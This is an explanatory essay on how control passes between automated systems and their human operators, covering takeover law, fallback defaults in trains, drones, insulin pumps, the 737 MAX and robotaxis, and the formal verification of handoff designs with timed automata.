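Germany's Road Traffic Act places a duty on the driver instead of setting a fixed time for the takeover. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay (*unverzüglich*) when the system requests it. The same duty applies without a request if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer operate as intended. For example, a driver who saw heavy smoke coming from the bonnet would have to take over even if the system had not sounded an alert.

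German civil law defines *unverzüglich* as "without culpable delay", which allows for the time a reasonable person needs. A driver who spends four seconds putting down a phone and checking the mirrors has probably complied, but one who finishes reading an article first probably has not. A driver who has fainted is not culpable for the delay, though the vehicle's registered keeper may still have to compensate the victims regardless of fault. This standard is fairer to an unready driver than a fixed cut-off but less predictable, because a court has to decide afterwards how quickly that person should have reacted.

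So responsibility can return to someone who is not ready, and this is clearer under the British rule than the German one. The clearest case is a sleeping driver, but a more common one may be a driver who takes over promptly and then handles the car badly. Merat's participants needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady a car in its lane. A driver who holds the wheel and glances at the road after five seconds has satisfied Regulation 157's guard, and neither country's law gives that driver another half-minute of immunity. A court could consider the circumstances when judging whether the driving was careless, and would be unreasonable not to.

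The data recorder that Regulation 157 requires should help establish when the car issued the takeover request and when the driver took control. It is less likely to show whether the driver had noticed a lorry in the next lane, which a court would have to infer from the steering and braking that followed.

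## What happens in other sectors when the operator does not respond?

Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver does not respond keeps control and brakes to a stop. Designers of trains, drones, medical devices and aircraft have made different choices about what the machine does when its operator does not respond, partly because some of these machines cannot stop.

| System | What starts the wait | Length of the wait | What happens if nobody responds |
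|---|---|---|---|
| Train entering an area where the track may be occupied | The change of driving mode | 5 seconds | The train brakes until the driver acknowledges |
| Drone that has lost its pilot's signal | The loss of signal | Whatever the user has set | The drone hovers or circles while waiting, then usually returns or lands |
| Insulin pump that cannot rely on its glucose readings | The switch to a fixed dose | 90 minutes | The pump leaves automatic mode |
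| Boeing 737 MAX as first delivered, with a faulty sensor | The pilot stops correcting the trim | 5 seconds | The aircraft pushes its nose down again |
| Driverless taxi unsure about a dark traffic light | A question to a remote assistant | Until someone answers | The car stays where it is |

### A train that brakes until the driver answers

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and shows the driver how far the train may go. On some stretches it can't guarantee that the track is clear, because another train may be standing there. The train then runs in On Sight mode, and the driver takes over the job of checking the track from the signalling, looking out for obstacles and going slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

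The European Railway Agency's *On Sight (OS)*, part of its handbook for drivers, describes how a train enters this mode. As the train approaches the area, a symbol appears on the driver's display, and the driver presses a button to acknowledge it. The mode changes when the driver acknowledges or when the train reaches the start of the area. If the driver has still not acknowledged five seconds after the change, the system applies the service brake, the train's ordinary brake. It releases the brake when the driver acknowledges, unless it is also braking for another reason. A train that enters too fast for the mode may brake at once, whatever the driver does.

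Five seconds is half of what a car driver gets under Regulation 157, but the train driver usually has longer because the symbol appears on the approach. However, if the signalling requests On Sight mode for the place where the train already is, the mode changes immediately and the driver has only the five seconds.

The mode change is unguarded because it happens at the boundary whether or not the driver has pressed anything. In the next five seconds, a train at 40 km/h travels 56 metres with no evidence that anyone is looking out of the window. The check comes afterwards, when the brakes are applied if the driver has not responded.

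Pressing the button is also weak evidence of attention, because a driver can do it out of habit. This is more tolerable on a railway than on a motorway. The mode has its own speed limit, so an inattentive driver should at least be going slowly, and an unnecessary stop does little harm because the signalling normally keeps other trains from running into a stationary one. The driver can also undo the braking with one press, whereas Regulation 157 requires a car driver who responds too late to restart the engine before using the automation again. Because unnecessary braking is so easy to reverse, the designers can use a short timer.

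### A drone that waits in the air

PX4 is free autopilot software for drones. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes two delays after a drone loses its pilot's radio signal. During the first, the software does not yet treat the signal as lost, and the drone keeps following the last command it received. The developers warn users to keep this delay short. During the second delay, which the user also sets, a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing drone circles. If the signal has not returned by the end, the drone takes the action the user chose beforehand, such as returning to its starting point or landing where it is.

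A drone pilot flying a long way from home can lengthen the second delay so that a brief loss of signal doesn't end the flight, while other pilots can set it to zero. The drone first enters a fairly safe state and waits there. A motorway car has much less freedom in how long it waits, because it uses up the road ahead in the meantime.

PX4 also usually responds to other failures by holding first, and the pilot can normally interrupt the hold by switching to a different flight mode. Moving the control sticks does not interrupt it. This is a sensible guard, since a pilot may be pushing a stick when the trouble starts without intending to take over. However, a frightened pilot who pushes harder will get no response from the drone and may not remember why.

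Hovering uses battery, so the drone can't wait indefinitely. By default, PX4 sends the drone home when it estimates that the remaining battery is only just enough for the return. This sets a deadline by distance and charge instead of by a fixed number of seconds:

longest wait = remaining flight time − time to fly home − time to land

Suppose a drone has 300 seconds of flight left, is a kilometre from home, flies at 10 metres per second and needs 60 seconds to land. It can wait 140 seconds for the operator to respond before it has to turn back. If it has to fly home against a wind of 4 metres per second, the return takes 167 seconds instead of 100, and the longest wait falls to 73 seconds. A timer set for calm air could therefore leave the drone unable to reach home in that wind.

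The arrangement is weaker when the drone loses its position estimate, for example because satellite signals fail, since it can't hover over a fixed point without one. If a multicopter is in a mode that needs its position, PX4 switches it to Altitude mode, which keeps the height steady and leaves sideways movement to the pilot. If the height estimate is lost too, the pilot gets even less help. The autopilot therefore returns part of the flying to a person immediately, instead of holding and waiting as it does after the other failure. As on Air France 447, the automation needs the readings it has lost. A fixed-wing drone can do better by circling at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the signal returns.

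Designers also have to decide whom the default protects. A drone that lands on the spot may survive but hit someone below. PX4 ranks its possible actions by severity and takes the more severe one if two failures call for different responses. The most severe actions include stopping the motors in flight, which does not protect people underneath. *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, a guide to the rival autopilot ArduPilot, explains that its normal settings aim to save the aircraft if the pilot loses control. ArduPilot's developers added another set for a flying competition whose rules put the safety of a defined region of airspace first, so losing the aircraft can be the better outcome.

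### An insulin pump that changes its dose

People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called the basal dose. In Auto Mode, the MiniMed 670G insulin pump adjusts this dose automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. *Safe Basal*, part of the instructions from the manufacturer, Medtronic, explains that when the pump can no longer rely on those readings, it switches to a constant dose calculated from the insulin it has recently delivered.

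Any of these conditions can cause the change:

- No sensor reading has arrived for more than five minutes.
- The user measures their blood glucose separately, and the result differs from the sensor's by 35 per cent or more.
- The pump detects that the sensor may be reading too low.
- The pump has been giving its minimum dose for two and a half hours, or its maximum for four.

The last condition is the sort of check for hidden faults that Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to have. A pump that has been at its maximum for four hours is working unusually hard, and its designers treat that as a reason to ask a person to check.

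In most of these cases, the user has to enter a new blood glucose measurement to resume Auto Mode. If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode without confirming that anyone is awake, so the deadline is unguarded by the definition used for cars.

It is a mild one, however, because in Manual Mode the pump still delivers insulin at basal rates that the user programmed in advance. By then, the pump has not adjusted the dose for 90 minutes, so the deadline mostly replaces one unresponsive dose with another, and the user has to act to restore the automation. The danger is that the programmed rates are wrong, since someone who has spent months in Auto Mode may not have updated them.

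The alerts leave the user less than the full 90 minutes to respond. If the sensor's signal disappears, the pump changes to the fixed dose after five minutes but alerts the user to the lost signal only after 30. The user then has about 65 minutes before the pump enters Manual Mode. Delaying the alert is reasonable, because interference often clears up without help and people soon stop using a device that wakes them every night for nothing. But 65 minutes is a small part of a night's sleep. Users can also turn off the separate alert to measure their blood glucose, which is on by default.

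The instructions do not show how often people end up in Manual Mode, which depends on how reliably the sensor works and how willing they are to prick a finger at three in the morning. If a design prompts people this way often, they may stop using it, even if its default is good in principle.

Some problems make the pump bypass the fixed dose. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists a high glucose alarm and a blocked flow of insulin among the alarms that make the pump leave Auto Mode. Changing the dose wouldn't help with a blockage, because the insulin isn't reaching the body. The person has to fix the pump or inject insulin some other way.

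### An airliner whose default is the pilot

An airliner can't stop in midair, so when the autopilots of Air France 447 and Comair 3272 disconnected, the crews were the only fallback. Designers can make an aircraft act automatically if the crew doesn't respond in time, as in the emergency descent that Inagaki describes. But for many failures they rely on the pilots to notice and correct the problem, and regulators approve the design partly on assumptions about how pilots will react.

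These assumptions affect what engineers have to build. An American manufacturer grades each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a more severe grade brings stricter safety requirements. The grade depends on what the manufacturer expects the crew to do. If it expects pilots to correct a failure promptly, it can grade the failure as less serious and build the equipment to a lower standard.

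The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX 8, after two crashed within five months. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor reported too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail again.

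This timer worked against the pilot. If the pilot reversed the software's action and then made no further input for five seconds, the software repeated it.

Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest grade. It told the NTSB that it had relied on these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots will readily recognise the unintended movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
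- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews will follow the emergency procedure they have memorised.

The third assumption came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which treats such forces as too brief to matter because it assumes the pilot "will take immediate action". The passage gives no number of seconds and doesn't cover a pilot who responds late or does something else.

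Boeing tested its assumptions on pilots in a simulator. The experimenters moved the tail as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the experimenters did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the same sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore faced several alarms, some of them misleading, instead of the single problem that the simulator pilots had to identify.

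Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the tail pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The captain began correcting about three seconds after MCAS first stopped pushing the nose down, but he only partly reversed the movement. After MCAS pushed the nose down again, the crew discussed the switches for the tail's trim motor and apparently used them to cut its power, a step in the correct procedure. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that the power was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections,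 and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

The response Boeing expected was possible. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault. They countered several movements before noticing the pattern, and the captain then cut the power to the trim motor. When he restored it, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Even they did not respond to the first movement in the way Boeing had assumed. In the terms nuclear regulators use for operators' actions, the correct response was feasible but not reliable.

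The NTSB concluded that the crews' responses differed and did not match the assumptions about how pilots would respond. It criticised the FAA's guidance more than the pilots, because the guidance let manufacturers assume a prompt response without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. It made seven recommendations and wanted manufacturers to use more robust methods to validate their assumptions about pilots. Indonesia and Ethiopia were leading the accident investigations, and the NTSB relied on their preliminary reports, so it judged the certification process and did not determine the cause of the accidents.

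A shorter time limit would not have solved the problem, because the Ethiopian captain reacted quickly and the Lion Air crew reacted repeatedly. The mistake was to assume that pilots who reacted quickly would also react correctly, and keep doing so for as long as the fault lasted. In effect, the readiness check was done years earlier, in a simulator, with different pilots and fewer alarms.

### One assistant, many driverless taxis

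A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody in the driving seat, so its requests for help go to a remote assistant. The assistant usually doesn't steer or brake. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a US Senate office's report on seven companies, assistants generally offer guidance or approve a plan, and the car does the driving. (Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.)

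On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

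The city's account is harsher. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. Dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

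SFCTA reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably a count of stoppages rather than cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop more than once. That is about one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, so the need for help was not rare. This ratio is rough because the counts of stoppages and signals may not cover the same hours.

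While the car waited for a response, it stayed where it was by default. That is cautious and mostly harmless for one car at a quiet junction, but when hundreds of cars do it in a city whose other traffic is also struggling, they block the roads that ambulances need. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one before another could move. Assistants who handle each car separately may not notice that one is blocking another.

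Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He saw no sign of a software fault in the cars, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. This seems right. Each car's default response was defensible, but Waymo also needed a default response for the fleet as a whole. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

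Several of the companies in the Markey report have another default for a failed connection. If the car can't communicate with an assistant in time, it seeks a safe stop, typically at the side of the road. But in December there were too few people, and a request can wait in a queue even when the connection works perfectly. The report focuses much more on the connection than on staffing. It compares average delays of between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, whose signals take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. That extra tenth of a second could matter to a moving car, but it makes no practical difference to one that has been sitting at a junction for ten minutes.

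Even when an assistant answers, the car may do the wrong thing. The same report describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would disregard dangerous advice.

### How long a queue makes a car wait

Suppose that one assistant receives 12 requests an hour and spends an average of two minutes on each. The assistant is busy for 24 minutes in the hour, which sounds comfortable. If the requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula for a single queue gives the share of requests that the assistant has not yet started on after a time *t*:

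P(wait > *t*) = (λ / μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

λ is the number of requests an hour, 12, and μ is the number the assistant could handle in an hour without pausing, 30. The first term is the chance that the assistant is already busy, 12/30 or 0.4. Ten seconds is 1/360 of an hour, so the second term is e^(−18/360), or 0.95. Multiplying them gives 38 per cent.

With 24 requests an hour, the same calculation gives 79 per cent. Doubling the number of requests raises the average wait from 80 seconds to eight minutes, because a busy assistant has little spare time to catch up.

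| Requests an hour | Assistants sharing the queue | Still waiting after 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 38% | 80 s |
| 24 | 1 | 79% | 8 min |
| 24 | 2 | 21% | 23 s |
| 240 | 10 | 35% | 25 s |

The last row shows why companies pool their assistants. Each of the ten is as busy as the single assistant with 24 requests, but a car waits only until any one of them is free.

These figures cover only the wait before an assistant starts, and the answer takes another two minutes on average. With one assistant and 12 requests an hour, 95 per cent of cars would still have no answer after ten seconds. A ten-second deadline like the one in Regulation 157 would be nearly useless here, and a robotaxi can be expected to use its default on most requests.

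The formula also assumes that cars request help independently of one another. A power cut breaks that assumption, since every car in the area meets a dark signal at about the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for its 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). At two minutes a request, they could handle 2,100 an hour, or one from each car every 86 minutes. If a power cut made 1,000 cars ask for help every 20 minutes, the assistants would receive 3,000 requests an hour. After an hour, 900 would be waiting, and a new one would take about 26 minutes to reach the front, even if all 70 assistants did nothing else.

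The two-minute and 20-minute figures are invented, because the real ones are not public. All seven companies in the Markey report refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 assistants are enough on an ordinary day, let alone in an emergency. Waymo's representatives also declined to give the San Francisco supervisors the ratio of assistants to cars, although the company had published how many it had of each two weeks earlier.

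Waymo's main technical remedy has been to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces λ in the formula. This is sensible because one software change works for the whole fleet at once, while assistants take time to hire. But it removes a human check when the roads are most confusing, so its safety depends on how well the cars decide on their own. It also prepares them only for power cuts. A flood or an earthquake would again cause many cars to request help at once, but with different problems.

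### A software agent waiting for approval

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, may also have to wait for a person, for example to approve deleting a file or sending a payment. If the person doesn't answer, the agent can keep waiting, cancel the action or treat silence as consent, as in the veto window on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Waiting is usually safer for an agent than for a car, because the payment just isn't sent in the meantime, though a task that stops halfway can leave files in a muddle. A less obvious risk is that the person answers after the situation has changed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that windows can change while an agent works, that permission prompts may appear after it has formed a plan, and that even a short delay can separate a check from the action it was meant to cover. Someone who clicks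 "approve" after returning from lunch may be approving a plan based on a screen that has since changed. An agent should therefore check the situation again after a long wait, and ask again if anything important has changed.

### What makes a default safe

A default needs to put the machine in a stable state, one that doesn't get worse while nobody acts. A stationary train and a drone on the ground are both stable. A hovering drone is stable for only a few minutes, and an aircraft with a faulty MCAS sensor was not stable at all, since every five seconds without a correction could make the situation worse. Stability also depends on the surroundings. The Waymo cars at the dark junctions were in no danger themselves, but their presence was making conditions in the city around them worse.

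Holding that state takes resources. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some waited so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Before its battery ran out, an assistant might have been able to help such a car find a way out, but afterwards it needed a tow truck.

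Someone also has to respond eventually. The train driver is already on board, and the owner of an insulin pump will wake up at some point, but a robotaxi depends on a company having enough staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. A bill described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee went further, requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis and a technician on the scene within ten minutes. At that ratio, a company running 3,000 cars at once would need 1,000 assistants on duty, compared with the 70 that Waymo had.

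The resources and the rescue have to fit together:

time the machine can hold its safe state ≥ time until someone arrives

A drone that can hover for two minutes should not rely on a pilot who is ten minutes away, so it lands and can wait there for days. An airliner could perhaps fly straight and level for hours on its remaining fuel, but nobody can board it to help, and someone or something must eventually land it. The car at the roadworks, stopped in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on and its driver asleep, can hold its position for as long as the battery lasts, but a lorry may hit it before then if the lorry driver does not notice it in time.

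## How can a handoff design be shown to have no gap?

Road tests can show that a handoff usually works, but they may miss a gap that appears only when a driver lets go of the wheel at a particular moment. Engineers can look for such gaps with a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the design. The model has to include time, because the danger in a takeover request arises when the deadline passes.

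### Four states and one clock

The usual model is a timed automaton, a set of states and running clocks. The term "guard" comes from this model. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) uses a version in which a step from one state to another may also reset a clock to zero, and a state may have an *invariant*, a condition that must stay true while the system is in that state.

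For the car at the roadworks, four states are enough:

- *Automatic*: the automation drives and has made no request.
- *Waiting*: the car has issued a takeover request, and the automation is still driving.
- *Manual*: the driver has control.
- *Safe stop*: the automation brakes to a standstill.

The clock *x* starts from zero when the car issues the request. The Waiting state has the invariant *x* ≤ 10, so the car must leave it within ten seconds. The variable *ready* is true whenever the driver passes the car's readiness test, and it can change at any time. The table compares three designs.

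| Design | Step from Waiting to Manual | Step from Waiting to Safe stop | If the driver is asleep at ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | *x* = 10 | None | The driver gets control |
| Guard only | *ready* and *x* ≤ 10 | None | The model has no legal next step |
| Guard and default | *ready* and *x* ≤ 10 | not *ready* and *x* = 10 | The car begins to stop |

The timer-only design has an unguarded deadline. A model checker finds the fault at once and prints the steps that lead to it: the car asks the driver to take over, ten seconds pass while the driver sleeps, and control becomes manual.

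The guard-only design also fails, though less obviously. At ten seconds, the guard blocks the step to Manual and the invariant forbids the car from staying in Waiting any longer, so time in the model can't advance. Computer scientists call this a *timelock*.

The timelock occurs because a guard permits a step but never forces one. FCUP's *Timed Automata*, a set of university course slides, explains that only an invariant can force a step. In the guard-only design, the invariant forces the car to leave Waiting when no step is available. Deleting the invariant would remove the timelock, but then the car could wait until it reached the cones.

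One wrong symbol can have the same effect. In RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking*, a lamp may stay on until its clock reads 2, but the guard on switching it off requires the clock to read less than 2. At exactly 2, the lamp can neither stay on any longer nor go off.

A real car would keep moving, and its software might crash or repeat its last command. The timelock also makes a simple safety check misleading. The guard-only design passes because no unready driver ever gets control, but that is only because the model stops at the moment the danger begins. Bowman and Gómez (2006), in *How to Stop Time Stopping*, warn that checking most properties gives correct results only for models without timelocks. Engineers should therefore look for timelocks before they trust any other result.

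The design with a guard and a default has a legal step for every case, because at ten seconds the car can take one step if the driver is ready and another if not. The design also needs a step from Safe stop to Manual, so that a driver who becomes ready while the car is braking can still take over.

A clock can show infinitely many values, so a computer can't check them one by one. *Complexity Issues in Automated Addition of Time-Bounded Liveness Properties* (Bonakdarpour and Kulkarni, 2006) describes the standard solution, which is to group clock values that allow the same things to happen next. Here there are 22 groups: the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10, the ten gaps between them, and everything above 10. With four states and two values of *ready*, the checker has at most 176 combinations to examine. Engineers normally use an existing tool for this, such as Uppaal, which Behrmann, David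 and Larsen (2005) introduce in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*.

### What to prove

A safe handoff needs at least three properties. In the formulas below, □ means "at all times", ◇≤10 means "at some point within the next ten seconds", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

- Nobody gets manual control without being ready: □(enter manual → ready)
- Every request ends in time: □(request → ◇≤10 (manual ∨ safe stop))
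- Exactly one controller is in charge: □((automation ∨ driver) ∧ ¬(automation ∧ driver))

The readiness property applies only when the driver enters Manual. If an engineer wrote □(manual → ready) instead, the driver would have to stay ready for the rest of the journey, and the design would fail the first time the driver glanced at a phone.

The time limit makes the second property testable. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shield synthesis* that no one can ever observe a system violating a requirement that something happen "eventually", because it may still happen later. A ten-second limit can be checked with a stopwatch. But the property requires only that the safe stop begin within those ten seconds. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds, so a stronger version would require manual control or a stationary car within 20 seconds.

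The third property rules out moments when nothing controls the car and moments when the driver and the automation steer against each other. It also rules out transferring control gradually. For a gradual transfer, engineers could instead prove that the driver's and the automation's shares of the steering always add up to one.

A car that responded to every request by stopping, and never let anyone drive, would satisfy all three properties but be useless. Designers therefore need a fourth property, for example that a driver who stays ready for one second gets control within that second.

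The design with a guard and a default, as written, fails this test. Suppose the driver becomes ready at five seconds and gives up at eight. The guard permits the car to hand over control during those three seconds, but nothing forces it to, so in the model the car can keep waiting and then stop. A second clock, started when the driver becomes ready, can force the transfer.

### Bad timing and broken parts

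Suppose the driver grasps the wheel and looks up exactly at the ten-second deadline. The model checker tries both orders. If the driver is ready first, the driver gets control. If the deadline comes first, the car begins to stop and the driver takes over a moment later. Both outcomes are safe, although under Regulation 157 a driver who took over during the stop could not reactivate the automation until the next engine start.

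The danger is greater if two computers decide separately. The steering computer might detect the driver's grip at 9.99 seconds and release the wheel, while the braking computer registers that time has run out and starts an emergency stop as if no one were driving. Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on which signal arrives first. The usual remedy is to have one component decide and the others follow. Engineers can't find this race by modelling the whole car as a single unit, so they have to model each computer and the delays between them.

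A driver may also be ready at 9.5 seconds and nod off at ten. The readiness property still holds, because the driver was ready when taking control. Designers could require one continuous second of readiness, using a clock that restarts whenever the driver looks away. The driver would then have to be ready by nine seconds to take over before the deadline. But a driver can pass any such test and fall asleep straight afterwards, so the model also needs a step from Manual back to Safe stop. If the monitor is faulty, that step could take control away from a capable driver.

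So far, *ready* has stood for both the driver's condition and the car's measurement of it. A realistic model needs a separate variable for each. The checker can then prove that the car hands over control only when its sensor reports a ready driver. If the sensor can be wrong, the checker can't prove that the driver is actually ready, and it will produce a counterexample in which a false reading puts a sleeping driver in control. Engineers then have to work with the probability of a false reading.

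Clocks can be wrong too. If a clock runs 1 per cent slow, the ten-second deadline arrives after 10.1 seconds, and at 130 km/h the car travels an extra 3.6 metres, which designers can easily allow for. A stopped clock is much worse because it never reaches the deadline, so the car stays in Waiting. An independent timer could start the safe stop if the main clock fails.

A flickering sensor could make the car switch between Manual and Safe stop several times a second, leaving the driver unsure who is in control. A minimum *dwell time* in each state prevents this. If the car must stay in every state for at least five seconds, it can switch at most 13 times in any minute. Larsen and Zimmermann use a similar rule in a conveyor-belt example, where commands must be at least eight seconds apart.

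A dwell time also prevents a model from taking infinitely many steps in a finite time. Bowman, Gomez and Su explain in *A Tool for the Syntactic Detection of Zeno-timelocks in Timed Automata* (2005) that this kind of timelock is very hard to detect with a model checker.

But a dwell time can also create a gap. If a driver takes over at five seconds and faints at six, a five-second dwell time in Manual would leave nobody in control for four seconds, or 133 metres at 120 km/h. The dwell time should delay optional changes, such as switching the automation back on, but not an emergency stop.

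### Letting an algorithm design the handoff

With *controller synthesis*, engineers write down the properties they want, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that satisfies them or reports that none exists. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, applied this to cars that occasionally need a driver. They set four criteria:

- The car decides when to request help from what has already happened, without relying on predictions.
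- It involves the driver as little as possible.
- It warns the driver at least *T* steps before a possible failure, where *T* represents the driver's response time.
- It drives correctly until the warning and for *T* − 1 steps afterwards.

The algorithm treats the surrounding traffic as an opponent. If a controller can follow the rules whatever the other vehicles do, the car needs no driver. Otherwise, the algorithm maps every sequence of moves by which the traffic could force a failure. It removes the situations that are too close to failure for a timely warning, then finds the set of moves with the lowest total weight such that every remaining route to failure includes at least one of them. When the car detects one of those moves, it warns the driver.

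An early warning may be unnecessary, because other vehicles would have to make several more unlucky moves before anything went wrong, and it leaves the driver in control for longer. For simplicity, Li and colleagues assumed that other vehicles choose each legal move with equal probability, though real drivers don't.

In the example, a car must follow another along a road divided into squares while a third car may block its view. With a warning time of one step, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should trigger a warning.

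Li and colleagues let the driver do anything, which is realistic. But their guarantee covers only the *T* − 1 steps after the warning, and they assume that the driver has taken over by then, so the deadline is in effect unguarded. The proof is sound, but it stops at the deadline, when a driver who is still asleep becomes dangerous. They also cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, much shorter than the slowest takeover times in later experiments.

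Adding a safe stop would repair the design if the car warned the driver early enough to wait for a response and then brake. But the algorithm requires every starting position to be at least *T* steps from failure, and a car that first detects a hazard 200 metres ahead may already be too close.

A *timed game* is a timed automaton in which a controller, here the car, chooses some actions and an opponent, here the driver, chooses the rest. The car can issue a request, release the wheel or brake. The driver can grasp the wheel, look away or faint, and the car can't command or prevent any of these. The car wins only if it has a strategy that works against everything the driver might do. In the guard-only design it has no such strategy, because the driver may never become ready. With a default, the car wins by waiting for the driver to be ready and braking at ten seconds if that hasn't happened.

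Commands also take time to work, which can turn a winning strategy into a losing one. In the conveyor example from Larsen and Zimmermann, a box passes through several stations, staying eight to ten seconds at each. A piston must push it off at the last station, but the push comes 13 or 22 seconds after the command. A box arriving at the second station is certain to be in front of the piston between 20 and 24 seconds later, so the controller can order the 22-second push when the box arrives. If the box might stay at each station for as little as six seconds, no strategy works, because there is no moment when the box is certain to be in front of the piston.

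A car has a similar problem if releasing the steering takes half a second. A driver who is ready when the software sends the command may have let go of the wheel by the time it takes effect. So the car has to check again at the moment of release that the driver is ready, and be able to cancel the command if not.

Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve every game with delayed commands if any number of commands can be pending at once. If the number is limited, an algorithm exists, although its running time can grow extremely fast. A car's handoff software needs only a few pending commands, so its game should be solvable. It is less clear whether a computer could solve a detailed model of the software in a reasonable time.

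Safe-SCAD, the project that produced DeepTake, used synthesis to design the controller that issues its driver alerts. The University of York claims that the system is formally guaranteed to meet key safety and performance requirements, even though it relies on a neural network.

Those guarantees depend on how the model represents drivers. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) left to future work controllers that tolerate variations in driver behaviour and controllers that adapt to individuals. The team later tested the prototype in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*. A controller that only issues alerts can reduce the number of unready drivers, but the car still needs a way to handle a driver who ignores every alert.

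### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

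Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce *run-time assurance*, which backs up a complex controller that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor watches the aircraft or car, and the backup changes the complex controller's commands only when safety requires it. The complex controller may be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person. Engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they update the complex controller, because the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

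The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which has not crashed yet but will. They distinguish the *constraint set*, where nothing has gone wrong yet, from the smaller *safe set*, where the backup can keep things from going wrong. At the roadworks, the car is in the constraint set until it hits the cones, but it leaves the safe set once the cones are closer than its stopping distance, which is 139 metres at 120 km/h if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If nobody has taken over by that point, the backup has to start braking, even if the takeover clock has not reached ten seconds.

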